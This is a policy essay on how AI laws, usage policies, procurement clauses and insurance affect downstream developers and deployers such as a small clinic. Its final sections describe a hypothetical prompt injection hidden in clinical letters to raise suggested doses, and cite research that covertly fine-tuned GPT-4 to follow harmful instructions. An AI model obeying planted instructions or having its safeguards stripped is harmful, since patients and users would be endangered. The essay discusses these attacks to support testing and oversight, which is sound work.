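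Spending seems a better measure than revenue for this purpose, since a laboratory can build a dangerous model before it has many customers. But regulators would have to decide which salaries and computers count as AI research, and a diversified technology company could classify its costs to stay under the threshold. Spending may still be easier to audit than training compute, because companies already keep accounts and outside auditors check them.

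The more serious objection is that a small firm's spending gives regulators little indication of how powerful its model is. The firm might copy another developer's methods cheaply or remove the safeguards from a model it downloaded. A company-level threshold high enough to exempt ordinary downstream developers would also exempt this one. California's legislature anticipated part of this problem, writing that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that new laws might then be necessary.

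There is still a strong case for basing thresholds on the company for the duties these laws impose now. Writing a framework and running a large evaluation programme are tasks for an organisation, and the few organisations able to do them are easy to identify. But to cover dangerous models from small firms, regulators would still need a test based on the model, preferably on what it can do. The EU's capability test is the closest existing example, although a small firm would find "most advanced" much harder to interpret than a number.

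By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions of a frontier model and of both kinds of developer. Under the law, it must look for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Developers can readily apply a definition based on compute before training, but Anthropic's correction of outside estimates suggests that compute is hard for outsiders to verify.

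### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a comparable law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act were also under discussion in early December. All three mainly concern developers of advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would go furthest, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Without waiting for Congress, a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

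In June, PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) described an earlier proposal that also focused on frontier developers and left most deployers outside its direct scope. A House draft that month would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would have barred states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The three December proposals would instead leave stronger state laws in place.

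The effect on downstream developers would depend largely on how a federal law defined a new model. If every modified version of an advanced model needed its own approval, a ten-person software firm could face the same procedure as the laboratory that supplied the model. A rule like the EU's one-third guideline would exempt almost all such firms, including the few whose changes made a model more dangerous.

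## Laws that put duties on deployers in the EU and Colorado

The frontier laws barely affect the clinic in the earlier example, because it only uses a model. Two other sets of rules gave duties to deployers as well as developers. The EU's AI Act also regulates AI systems for sensitive uses, whoever trained the underlying model. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Legislators loosened both in 2026, before the main duties had started.

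### What the EU asks of a deployer

The AI Act treats a system as "high-risk" if its purpose is on a list that includes screening job applicants and judging creditworthiness. It also treats AI as high-risk in some products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. The software firm's dosing tool would probably be high-risk for this second reason.

The clinic's duties as a deployer appear in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It would have to:

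- follow the provider's instructions;
- give trained staff the authority to oversee the tool;
- make sure that any data it feeds in are relevant and representative;
- monitor the tool, stop using it if it seems dangerous, and tell the provider and the authorities;
- keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell affected workers before using it in the workplace.

A deployer that uses AI from the list to help make decisions about people must also tell those people. The provider has much more to do, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows:

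| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests before, during and after development; states the system's accuracy | Monitors the system in use |
| Records | Technical documentation for 10 years; a quality management system | Logs for at least six months |
| Before use | Conformity assessment (a formal check against the Act) and CE marking | Staff training and notices |
| If something goes wrong | Corrects, disables or recalls the system | Suspends use and reports the problem |

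None of the duties in the deployer's column requires an evaluation before use. The closest is the duty to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a listed system. It applies to public bodies, private firms providing public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it might harm, and what they will do if it does. They don't have to test the system, and they can reuse an assessment that the provider has written. But small firms are not exempt, so a local bank that uses an AI credit score has to produce an assessment.

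### How a deployer becomes a provider

The clinic would take on the provider's duties if it put its own name on the dosing tool, although a contract can leave those duties with the software firm. It would also take them on if it substantially modified the tool. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the tool's compliance or its purpose. Retraining the tool to suggest doses for children, when the firm had assessed it only for adults, would probably qualify.

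Repurposing a system is easier to do by accident. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally high-risk, but ranking job applicants is on the list of high-risk uses. If the clinic starts using a chatbot for that, the clinic may become a provider without changing any code. It would then need a quality management system and a conformity assessment for a product whose inner workings it cannot inspect.

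When a customer turns an AI system into a high-risk one and becomes its new provider, the original provider must help. Since July 2026, the EU AI Act has specified that this help includes sharing documentation and known failure modes and giving access for testing, where relevant. Authorities can fine an original provider that refuses. But a provider owes no such help if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The prospect of a fine gives chatbot companies another reason to include that prohibition in their terms.

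A clinic without a lawyer might check its position with a free online tool. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of these tools, one of which had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. They ran six imaginary cases through the eight tools that use questionnaires and collected 48 reports. Many gave a risk level without establishing whether the user was a provider or a deployer, which is what the clinic most needs to know. The tools also covered duties on data, robustness and rights assessments less consistently than risk levels. Tao and colleagues concluded that the tools are useful only for early orientation and could give firms a false sense of compliance.

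### The Digital Omnibus

The rules for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them:

| High-risk systems | Old start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

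Deployers' duties move to the same dates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The EU says it changed the dates because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities, which made compliance cost more than expected.

The postponement will still have effects after the new dates pass, because the Act exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. Selling a single unit is enough to qualify, so if the software firm sells one copy of its dosing tool in July 2028, it can keep selling the same design to new customers without meeting the high-risk rules. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

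A firm therefore has a reason to release a product before the deadline and then avoid improving it. Avoiding changes may be hard if the product is built on a general-purpose model, since laboratories often replace their models and switching could count as a significant change.

The Omnibus also extended some of the Act's concessions for small firms to small mid-caps, which have outgrown the EU's definition of small and medium-sized enterprises (fewer than 250 staff, with financial limits). The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) limits the class to firms with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or total assets of up to €129 million. Portugal's trade agency, Portugal Global, puts the number of small mid-caps at nearly 38,000.

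The EU wanted to soften the jump in duties at 250 staff. It has moved much of that jump to 750 staff, a size fewer firms reach. Firms may also have to keep track of two definitions of a small mid-cap. In June 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed to use a limit of 1,000 staff in other EU laws, according to European Family Businesses' *Small Mid-Caps (SMCs)*. The AI Act refers to the earlier definition.

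Small mid-caps and smaller firms can describe a high-risk system on a simplified form, which the Commission must produce and outside assessors must accept. Their quality management systems can be proportionate to their size. The maximum fine for most breaches is 3% of turnover or €15 million, and for these firms the lower figure applies. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €3 million, and a large company with the same turnover up to €15 million. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models use the higher figure.

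Providers that are microenterprises, with fewer than ten staff, could already simplify parts of their quality systems. The ten-person software firm was one employee too large to qualify, but the Omnibus extended the concession to all small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies.

None of this excuses a provider from managing risks, testing for accuracy or reporting serious incidents.

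Deployers gained much less. Their list of duties is the same whatever their size, although they can now refer to an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it. The Omnibus also weakened the duty of providers and deployers to make sure that their staff understand AI. They now only have to support their staff in learning about it.

### Where the cost figures come from

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) repeats two common estimates of what the Act will cost. One is that bringing a system into compliance could cost up to €400,000, and the other is that compliance could add 17% to development costs. Both estimates date from 2021, when the Act was only a proposal. They can't reflect what firms have spent on the high-risk rules, because those rules haven't started.

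Yew and colleagues give two references for the €400,000, and one of them is the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which is four years older than the proposal and can't be the source. The figure became well known through the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, which applied it to a small firm with a turnover of €10 million. It matches numbers in a study that Renda and colleagues wrote for the Commission, which put a new quality management system at up to about €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain:

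€330,000 + €71,400 ≈ €400,000

So the estimate is mostly the one-time cost of setting up a company-wide system, taken at the top of the range, plus a year's upkeep. A firm that already has such a system would pay much less, and makers of medical devices need one anyway.

The 17% comes from the same study but counts something else. The researchers imagined an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop and estimated the work needed to meet the requirements on data, records, information, human oversight and accuracy:

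€29,277 ÷ €170,000 ≈ 17%

This figure assumes the firm was doing none of that work already, and it leaves out the quality management system, so it is a maximum for one product rather than a forecast for the average firm.

A small firm with one product would spend far more on the quality system than on the product's own paperwork. A firm with 20 products could spread the system's cost across all of them, much as a large bank spreads the cost of compliance staff. So the concessions on quality systems are probably worth more to small providers than the simplified form.

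These figures are for providers. For deployers, the Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that human oversight would take staff time worth about €5,000 to €8,000 a year. That seems modest for a hospital but significant for a firm with three employees. The estimate predates the final text, so it doesn't reflect every duty deployers now have.

### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado's first law, SB 24-205, required more of deployers than EU law does. They had to take care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, run a risk-management programme, and carry out an impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, the risk of discrimination, the data it used, and the measures the deployer used to judge its performance.

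Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the programme and the assessments if they used the system as the developer intended and did not train it on their own data. They also had to pass on any impact assessment the developer had done. A 40-person clinic could have bought a tool for screening job applicants and used it without doing its own assessment, but it would have lost the exemption if it had fine-tuned the tool on its own hiring records. Testing for both size and retraining is better than testing for size alone, because a firm that retrains a system can introduce faults its developer has never seen.

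Colorado's law was due to take effect in February 2026. Business groups objected to its assessments and risk-management duties, as the law firm Lathrop GPM recounts, and legislators postponed it to 30 June. In April xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to stop it. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Colorado's attorney general said the state would not enforce the law that summer while the replacement was pending, Lowenstein Sandler reports.

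### What replaced it

On 14 May 2026 Governor Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the 2024 law. The new law covers automated technology that "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. From 1 January 2027, developers must give deployers information about it. Deployers no longer have to write impact assessments, and their duties are now mainly to the person affected.

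Under Colorado's new AI law, an employer must tell job applicants beforehand if it uses software to score them. If it rejects an applicant, it must explain the decision in plain language within 30 days, including the part the software played. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask for a person to review the decision. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026), describes these rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 a firm has 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated.

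The new law also makes allowances for insurers, lenders, regulated medical devices and health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The 2024 law had few or none of these allowances.

The change mainly helps larger deployers. Most deployers with fewer than 50 employees would have been exempt from the assessments anyway, and the 2024 law already required them to notify people and explain adverse decisions. Some of the 2018 relief for US banks similarly went to very large ones.

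Colorado's attorney general still has to define "materially influences." Draft rules in August offered a stricter and a looser test of when software counts as more than a trivial factor in a decision. If a low level of influence is enough, the law covers an employer whose software ranks applications but leaves every decision to a manager.

A revised draft followed on 6 October, with a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that this promise would not bind later decisions and that the office had not published a cost estimate. Banking and technology groups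 also complained about the short time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

Firms have had to prepare without knowing whether the start date will hold. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law too (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). In early October, the case was still pending and enforcement remained suspended (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

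### California's higher thresholds

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day, but many firms will fall outside them. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls the two states' thresholds vastly different, because California's rules apply only to businesses that its consumer privacy law covers. That law generally covers a business if it has more than about $26.6 million in annual revenue, if it buys, sells or shares the personal data of at least 100,000 people or households, or if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such data.

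California's rules also apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, whereas Colorado's apply if it materially influences the decision. A small employer whose manager properly reviews every score could therefore be outside California's rules for two reasons and still have duties in Colorado.

California requires the larger firms and data businesses it covers to carry out a risk assessment if they use such technology for a significant decision. Colorado has dropped that requirement and replaced it with a lighter duty that applies to almost everyone.

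### Three tiers of lawful avoidance

Yew and colleagues looked for ways firms could follow the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. They call this "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, and it is close to regulatory arbitrage. They sort it into three tiers by how much of the Act a firm escapes. In the first, the firm keeps its product outside the Act altogether. In the second, it claims an exemption. In the third, it accepts that the Act applies but gets itself or its product into a category with fewer duties.

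They wrote in 2025 that there was little documented avoidance of the Act so far. Most of their evidence is from other laws:

| Tier | Predicted under the AI Act | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A person outside the EU passes on an AI system's advice, so that the firm can say no AI output reached the EU | Google argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to work on remote servers; the court refused to dismiss the case |
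| Exemptions | A firm labels commercial development as scientific research | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption |
| Categories | A firm sells a tool for schools as a general-purpose product; a deployer changes a system's prompts but not its training, to avoid becoming a provider | Companies already offer general-purpose AI for education; Microsoft told students who wanted their data that their school was responsible |

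The examples in the last column show that firms respond to definitions, but not that these tactics will work under the AI Act. Google's argument failed at that stage. Selling a general-purpose chatbot to schools may simply be good business, and a deployer that writes a prompt instead of retraining a model may be choosing the cheaper method rather than avoiding a duty.

Narrowing a product's stated purpose looks more practical than some of the other predicted tactics. It costs almost nothing, and a provider that rules out high-risk uses has less to test. Customers who ignore the restriction take over the provider's duties. The Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems. Sending every decision through an employee abroad would be expensive, and the Act's introduction states that it should cover foreign systems whose output is intended for use in the EU.

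Another easy tactic is to keep a person nominally in charge. Yew and colleagues note that Workday, which sells recruitment software, has promoted rules that would apply only when AI is a "controlling" factor in a decision. Under such a rule, or one like California's, an employer could ask a manager to approve each of the software's rankings and argue that the manager decided. People tend to rely too much on such advice, so the decisions might hardly change. Colorado's wording is harder to avoid this way.

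The lack of observed avoidance is weak evidence that the Act is robust. The high-risk duties won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so firms have had little reason to avoid them yet.

### Tailoring or delay

The argument for the EU's postponement is that the standards are missing. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and without a standard a provider has to guess what that means. Small American banks had to guess what examiners wanted from model validation, and many did far more than they needed to. Without the postponement, a ten-person software firm or a consultant it hired could have made the same mistake.

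But the postponement applies to firms of every size, so it doesn't tailor the rules to smaller ones. The EU could have started on time for the largest providers, which have lawyers and test teams, and given smaller ones longer. A drawback is that even large firms would have lacked the standards, but this approach would have produced some experience of the rules before small firms had to follow them. Instead, companies of every size have gained 12 to 16 months to put products on the market that may never have to comply. The simplified forms and scaled quality systems do fit the rules to the size of the firm, and the EU could have introduced them without moving the dates.

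Defenders of Colorado's new law argue that it is an improvement. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as shifting focus from the technology to its real-world effects. A rejected applicant may well get more from an explanation and a review of the decision than from an assessment in the employer's files. A small employer can also handle a few appeals more easily than a risk-management programme.

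The weakness is that discrimination often shows only when groups are compared. If software rejects 60% of women and 50% of equally qualified men, each rejected woman sees only her own decision, and the explanation she receives may be accurate. The 2024 law's assessments were meant to make deployers compare the groups. State discrimination law still applies, and the new law divides liability between developers and deployers according to fault. Both therefore have a reason to check for discrimination, but neither has to do so before harm occurs. Colorado could have kept the assessments for large deployers, as California has in effect done.

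Colorado's change is more lasting than the EU's because it removed a duty that the EU only postponed for certain deployers. But the EU could still change its new dates. They are fixed in law regardless of when the standards are ready, so if the standards are late again, companies can make the same case for another postponement in 2027.

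## Evaluation demands passed on through contracts, procurement and insurance

A small firm that has few or no duties under these laws may still face demands from the laboratory that supplies its model, from its customers or from an insurer, none of whom has to follow the statutory exemptions. Most of these demands are for human review, records or promises, and few require the firm to run a test.

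### A laboratory's terms of use

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses its Claude models, including the customers of firms that build products on them. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The policy treats recommendations about individuals as high-risk in 11 areas, including medicine, credit, insurance, housing and employment.

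Suppose the medical software firm in the earlier example builds its tool on Claude. The high-risk rules would apply if the tool suggested doses, but probably not if it only drafted patient notes, because they exclude internal drafting and summaries. A person with the right training, and a licence if the law requires one, must review each suggested dose and have the authority to change it. Someone must also tell the patient that AI helped produce the advice. The rules don't require the firm or the clinic to measure how often the suggested doses are wrong.

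A small bank that uses Claude to recommend lending decisions would need an employee to review approvals as well as refusals. Anthropic waives the review for a few decisions that wholly favour the person, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for loan approvals.

These duties have grown without any legislature voting on them. Anthropic said in its 2025 *Usage Policy Update* that its high-risk rules applied only to output that reached consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The current policy has no such limit. Anthropic can enforce the policy by warning a customer, slowing its access or cutting it off.

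The policy may also discourage some testing. It forbids customers from deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards, including by jailbreaking or prompt injection, without Anthropic's authorisation. The rule makes sense because an attacker could always claim to be testing. But a software firm that wants to know whether a malicious letter could trick its dosing tool may have to ask permission first, and a busy firm might skip the test.

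### Selling to the US government

In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies what to ask of companies that sell them language models. The memo, Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, carries out an executive order against ideological bias in AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, agencies must at least request an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. The card, written by the developer, must summarise the model's training, the known risks and what the developer did about them, and the model's benchmark scores.

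Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) explains that a federal agency may also ask for the results of bias evaluations, the standing instructions given to the model, and any changes made by third parties, depending on how it plans to use the model. An agency can therefore ask for more than the EU guarantees to a downstream developer. But Hickok (2026) objects that the memo allows vendors to evaluate themselves.

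The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, has since written a standard contract clause, effective 19 October 2026, that covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that a June draft exempted models inside common products such as word processors. The final clause, however, expressly covers document and productivity tools.

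The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* and Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describe the contractor's main duties. It must:

- use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, and document that it did so;
- collect attestations from subcontractors and pass the relevant terms on to them;
- report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours;
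- report within seven days any material change that makes the model significantly more biased, less accurate or less well guarded.

The government may run its own automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and can suspend use of the model at any time. The contractor's work is mostly vetting, recording and reporting.

The clause covers a small subcontractor because of the data it handles and the work it does on the model. The June draft had instead defined four supplier roles, each with its own terms. An Nvidia executive had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the GSA moved in that direction.

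The duty to report changes could be hard to meet for a ten-person firm that rents its model from a laboratory. If the laboratory alters the model without announcing it, the firm may find out only when its users complain. The firm could ask the laboratory to promise to give notice of changes, but it has little bargaining power.

A firm that downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public but whose training code and data are not) for free may have no contract with the developer in which to put the required terms. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called the draft's terms for developers of such models unworkable. The final clause doesn't require contractors to pass down the rules on foreign control for fully open models, but it still does for open-weight ones.

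### Insurers are excluding the risk

An insurer could agree to cover AI only if the customer tests it. So far, the standard forms mostly remove the cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording for American insurers, introduced three exclusions for general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) summarises them:

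| Form | What it excludes if it arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

The insurance agents' association's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* says the forms define generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, which would include an ordinary chatbot. The operative sentence of CG 40 48, in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), has no exception for systems that were carefully tested.

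If the dosing tool injured a patient, an insurer that had added CG 40 47 to the software firm's policy could refuse the claim even if the firm had evaluated the tool well. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for other kinds of policy, including those that cover professional mistakes. The exclusion extends to the insured firm's own rules and procedures for AI, so a firm accused of testing badly might have no cover for that claim either.

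It is too early to say how common the exclusions are. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of exclusions in force in August and no replacement cover from insurers in the regulated "admitted" market. That figure doesn't give a rate without the total number of policies. A month later, Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, warned that some businesses may have gaps in cover that their brokers haven't noticed.

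The exclusions can still lead to demands from customers. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that one of these forms could put a builder in breach of a contract or weaken its bid. A hospital that requires its suppliers to carry liability insurance might likewise turn the software firm away. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, thinks some insurers will charge extra for AI risk instead of excluding it. Those insurers would have a reason to ask for test results, because they would need a way to set the price.

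### Certificates and bank supervisors

A customer that doesn't want to examine a supplier itself can ask for a certificate. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization (unrelated to the Insurance Services Office, also called ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Organisations of any size that develop, supply or use AI can adopt the standard. To earn the certificate, a firm must assess its AI risks and its systems' effects on people, choose which of the standard's listed controls it needs, justify omitting the rest, and audit itself. An outside auditor then checks that it does these things.

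The certificate covers how the firm manages AI. It sets no minimum performance standard for products, so a dosing tool that is wrong one time in ten could come from a certified firm. The firm also chooses which activities to have certified, and a hasty buyer may not check that they include work on the tool. The certificate does make it more likely that someone at the firm is responsible for testing and keeps a record of it.

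Small banks pass on demands to suppliers because their supervisors expect them to. In their *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), US banking regulators advise a bank to investigate a supplier before signing, negotiate suitable terms and monitor the supplier afterwards, with more care where the risk is greater. This advice covers more than models, for which banks already had separate guidance on checking vendors' products. If a bank lacks the power to get the information or terms it wants, the regulators expect it to understand the risk it is taking, and perhaps to look elsewhere. Banks may also share the work of checking a supplier, which could save a vendor with many small customers from answering much the same questions for each one.

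### One test result on its way to a clinic

A system card typically reports how well the model resists prompt injection, as OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra does. A laboratory might find, for example, that its model obeyed 1 in 1,000 malicious instructions planted in web pages and files.

The software firm can't simply repeat that figure to its customers. Its tool reads clinical letters and can look up drugs, so an attacker might hide an instruction in a letter to make the tool suggest a higher dose. The laboratory never tested for this, and the firm's further training may have weakened the model's resistance. If the laboratory's terms allow it, the firm can test the finished tool on sample letters with planted instructions. But it probably won't see the cases in which the original model failed, which would help it choose what to test. It also usually can't test a rented model with the laboratory's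 safeguards switched off, so it may not know how much its product depends on them.

By the time the result reaches the clinic, it may be one line in a sales document saying that the tool resisted attacks in testing. The clinic does have its own letters, computers and staff. It could invent some patients, plant instructions in 50 of their letters, and see what the tool suggests. If the tool ignores all 50, the highest failure rate *p* that is still reasonably consistent with the result satisfies

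(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 5%, which gives *p* ≈ 5.8%

So a perfect score on 50 letters rules out only failure rates above about 6%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% would take a perfect score on about 300 letters. The clinic can detect frequent failures itself, but it has to rely on the two companies for evidence about rare ones. A small bank whose model reads applicants' bank statements could run the same test and would face the same limit.

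The clinic can also show its doctors a wrong dose and see whether they catch it, which neither company can easily do. In September California strengthened this last check by doctors. Its new laws protect clinicians' right to use their own judgement when AI tools help with patient care, and place duties on the tools' developers, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026).

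If the laboratory replaces its model in March, the system card, the firm's test results and the clinic's results from its 50 letters all go out of date at once. The clinic could run its letters again in an afternoon if someone told it about the change. Federal agencies have the seven-day rule for this, but a private clinic is entitled to notice only if its contract requires it.

Many deployers with more resources than a clinic don't test models themselves. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed answers from about 2,400 hospitals to a 2023 survey. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to have run these checks. The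 answers were self-reported, and a "yes" could mean anything from a quick comparison to a thorough study. The survey also mostly predates generative AI in hospitals and leaves out independent clinics, which probably test less.

### What California enacted in SB 813

An outside expert could do the tests that a clinic can't. On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 813, which sets up a way for the state to recognise such experts as verifiers. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by Sen. McNerney's office, calls the law a landmark, but the statute expressly says that it doesn't require anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI to hire a verifier or undergo an audit.

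The enacted text of *SB 813*, reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. A verifier may accept a normal fee from the company it examines, but the fee can't depend on the result.

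The June version of the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), but the enacted version leaves the work to an existing agency. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out "covered" audits after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Both laws define a covered audit as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A consultant who only measured the dosing tool's accuracy for a hospital might not need to register.

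Under SB 813, lawsuits may still create demand for verification. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A company worried about lawsuits so has a reason to buy an audit, and its customers may start to ask for one. Audits could then become a requirement in practice, as model validation did for American banks.

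Buyers may learn less from the scheme than they expect. SB 813 requires verifiers to report each year on their methods and funding, but not to publish their findings about any product. It also doesn't specify how long a finding remains valid after a model changes. The ban on fees tied to results is sensible, but verifiers may still want to keep clients satisfied so that they return the next year.

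The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both bills because they could give California its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the bills. The legislature partly anticipated the complaint by telling the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and accept similar audits where practicable. That would help small firms most, since they can least afford to pay for the same audit twice.

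### Better practice or more paperwork

Private demands can improve practice sooner than laws do. Anthropic's rules on medical and credit recommendations already apply, a year before the EU's first duties for high-risk AI systems take effect. A large buyer can also obtain evidence that a small one couldn't, and once a laboratory has written a system card for the federal government, it can give the same card to a clinic at almost no cost.

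The GSA also had to consult the companies it would bind. It took two rounds of comments, received more than 75 in the second, and capped what a contractor owes for shutting down a system after a breach of contract at 25% of the order's value, or $50,000 on a $200,000 order. A small supplier given a hospital's standard contract is not consulted in this way.

Much of the extra work may also produce no new evidence. Suppose the software firm sells to 30 hospitals, each with its own AI questionnaire that takes 20 hours to complete. Completing them all would take 600 hours, about a third of one employee's working year, and the answers could all come from the same few tests. The firm might learn more about its tool by spending those hours testing it. The best remedy is for buyers to accept a common report, but no buyer has much reason to give up its own form.

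The objection about liability is stronger. Under Anthropic's policy, the person who reviews a recommendation is responsible for its accuracy. This is partly reasonable, because a doctor is well placed to judge whether a dose suits a patient. But the doctor can't tell from one patient how often the tool is wrong, or for which patients, and the policy doesn't require anyone to find out. If the software firm's insurer excludes generative AI from its coverage, the firm may be unable to pay for an injury that better testing would have prevented. A hospital or AI laboratory that leaves the responsibility with a smaller party should at least have to share its relevant test results and say when the model changes.

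## Who should evaluate an adapted model, and how thoroughly

A contract can make a small firm responsible for a model it has no good way to test. Legislators could instead divide the testing according to who can find which faults, and at what cost. Williams and colleagues compare three ways to divide it when one company has trained a model and another has changed it.

### How an adaptation adds risk

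A downstream developer can make a model more dangerous by weakening its safeguards or by improving its abilities. Weakening the safeguards is cheap and sometimes accidental. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4, through an interface OpenAI offers its customers, so that it followed harmful instructions. In another experiment, fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data also made models less safe.

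Improving a model after training can also be cheap. Williams and colleagues discuss a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, which estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same benchmark gains as techniques applied after training. For most techniques, it was more than five times the original amount, and for many it was more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

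Suppose a model took 10²⁵ operations to train. A downstream developer might use fewer than 10²³ more to raise its benchmark score to a level that would otherwise have required 5 × 10²⁵ operations of training. The EU's one-third guideline would not cover this developer, because a third of the original training compute is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. But the gains apply to particular benchmarks, and laboratories now use many of the techniques that produce them, which probably leaves downstream developers less room to improve a model.

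Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modified model caused harm, perhaps because such cases are hard to prove. News reports about a fake pornographic image, for example, rarely establish whether someone had modified the model that produced it.

### Who should carry the duty

The most direct option is to regulate downstream developers. A regulator could then act against a firm that removes safeguards, without relying on the laboratory to do so. Well-meaning firms would also know what to check. Even if firms only had to register, regulators would know who is modifying which models.

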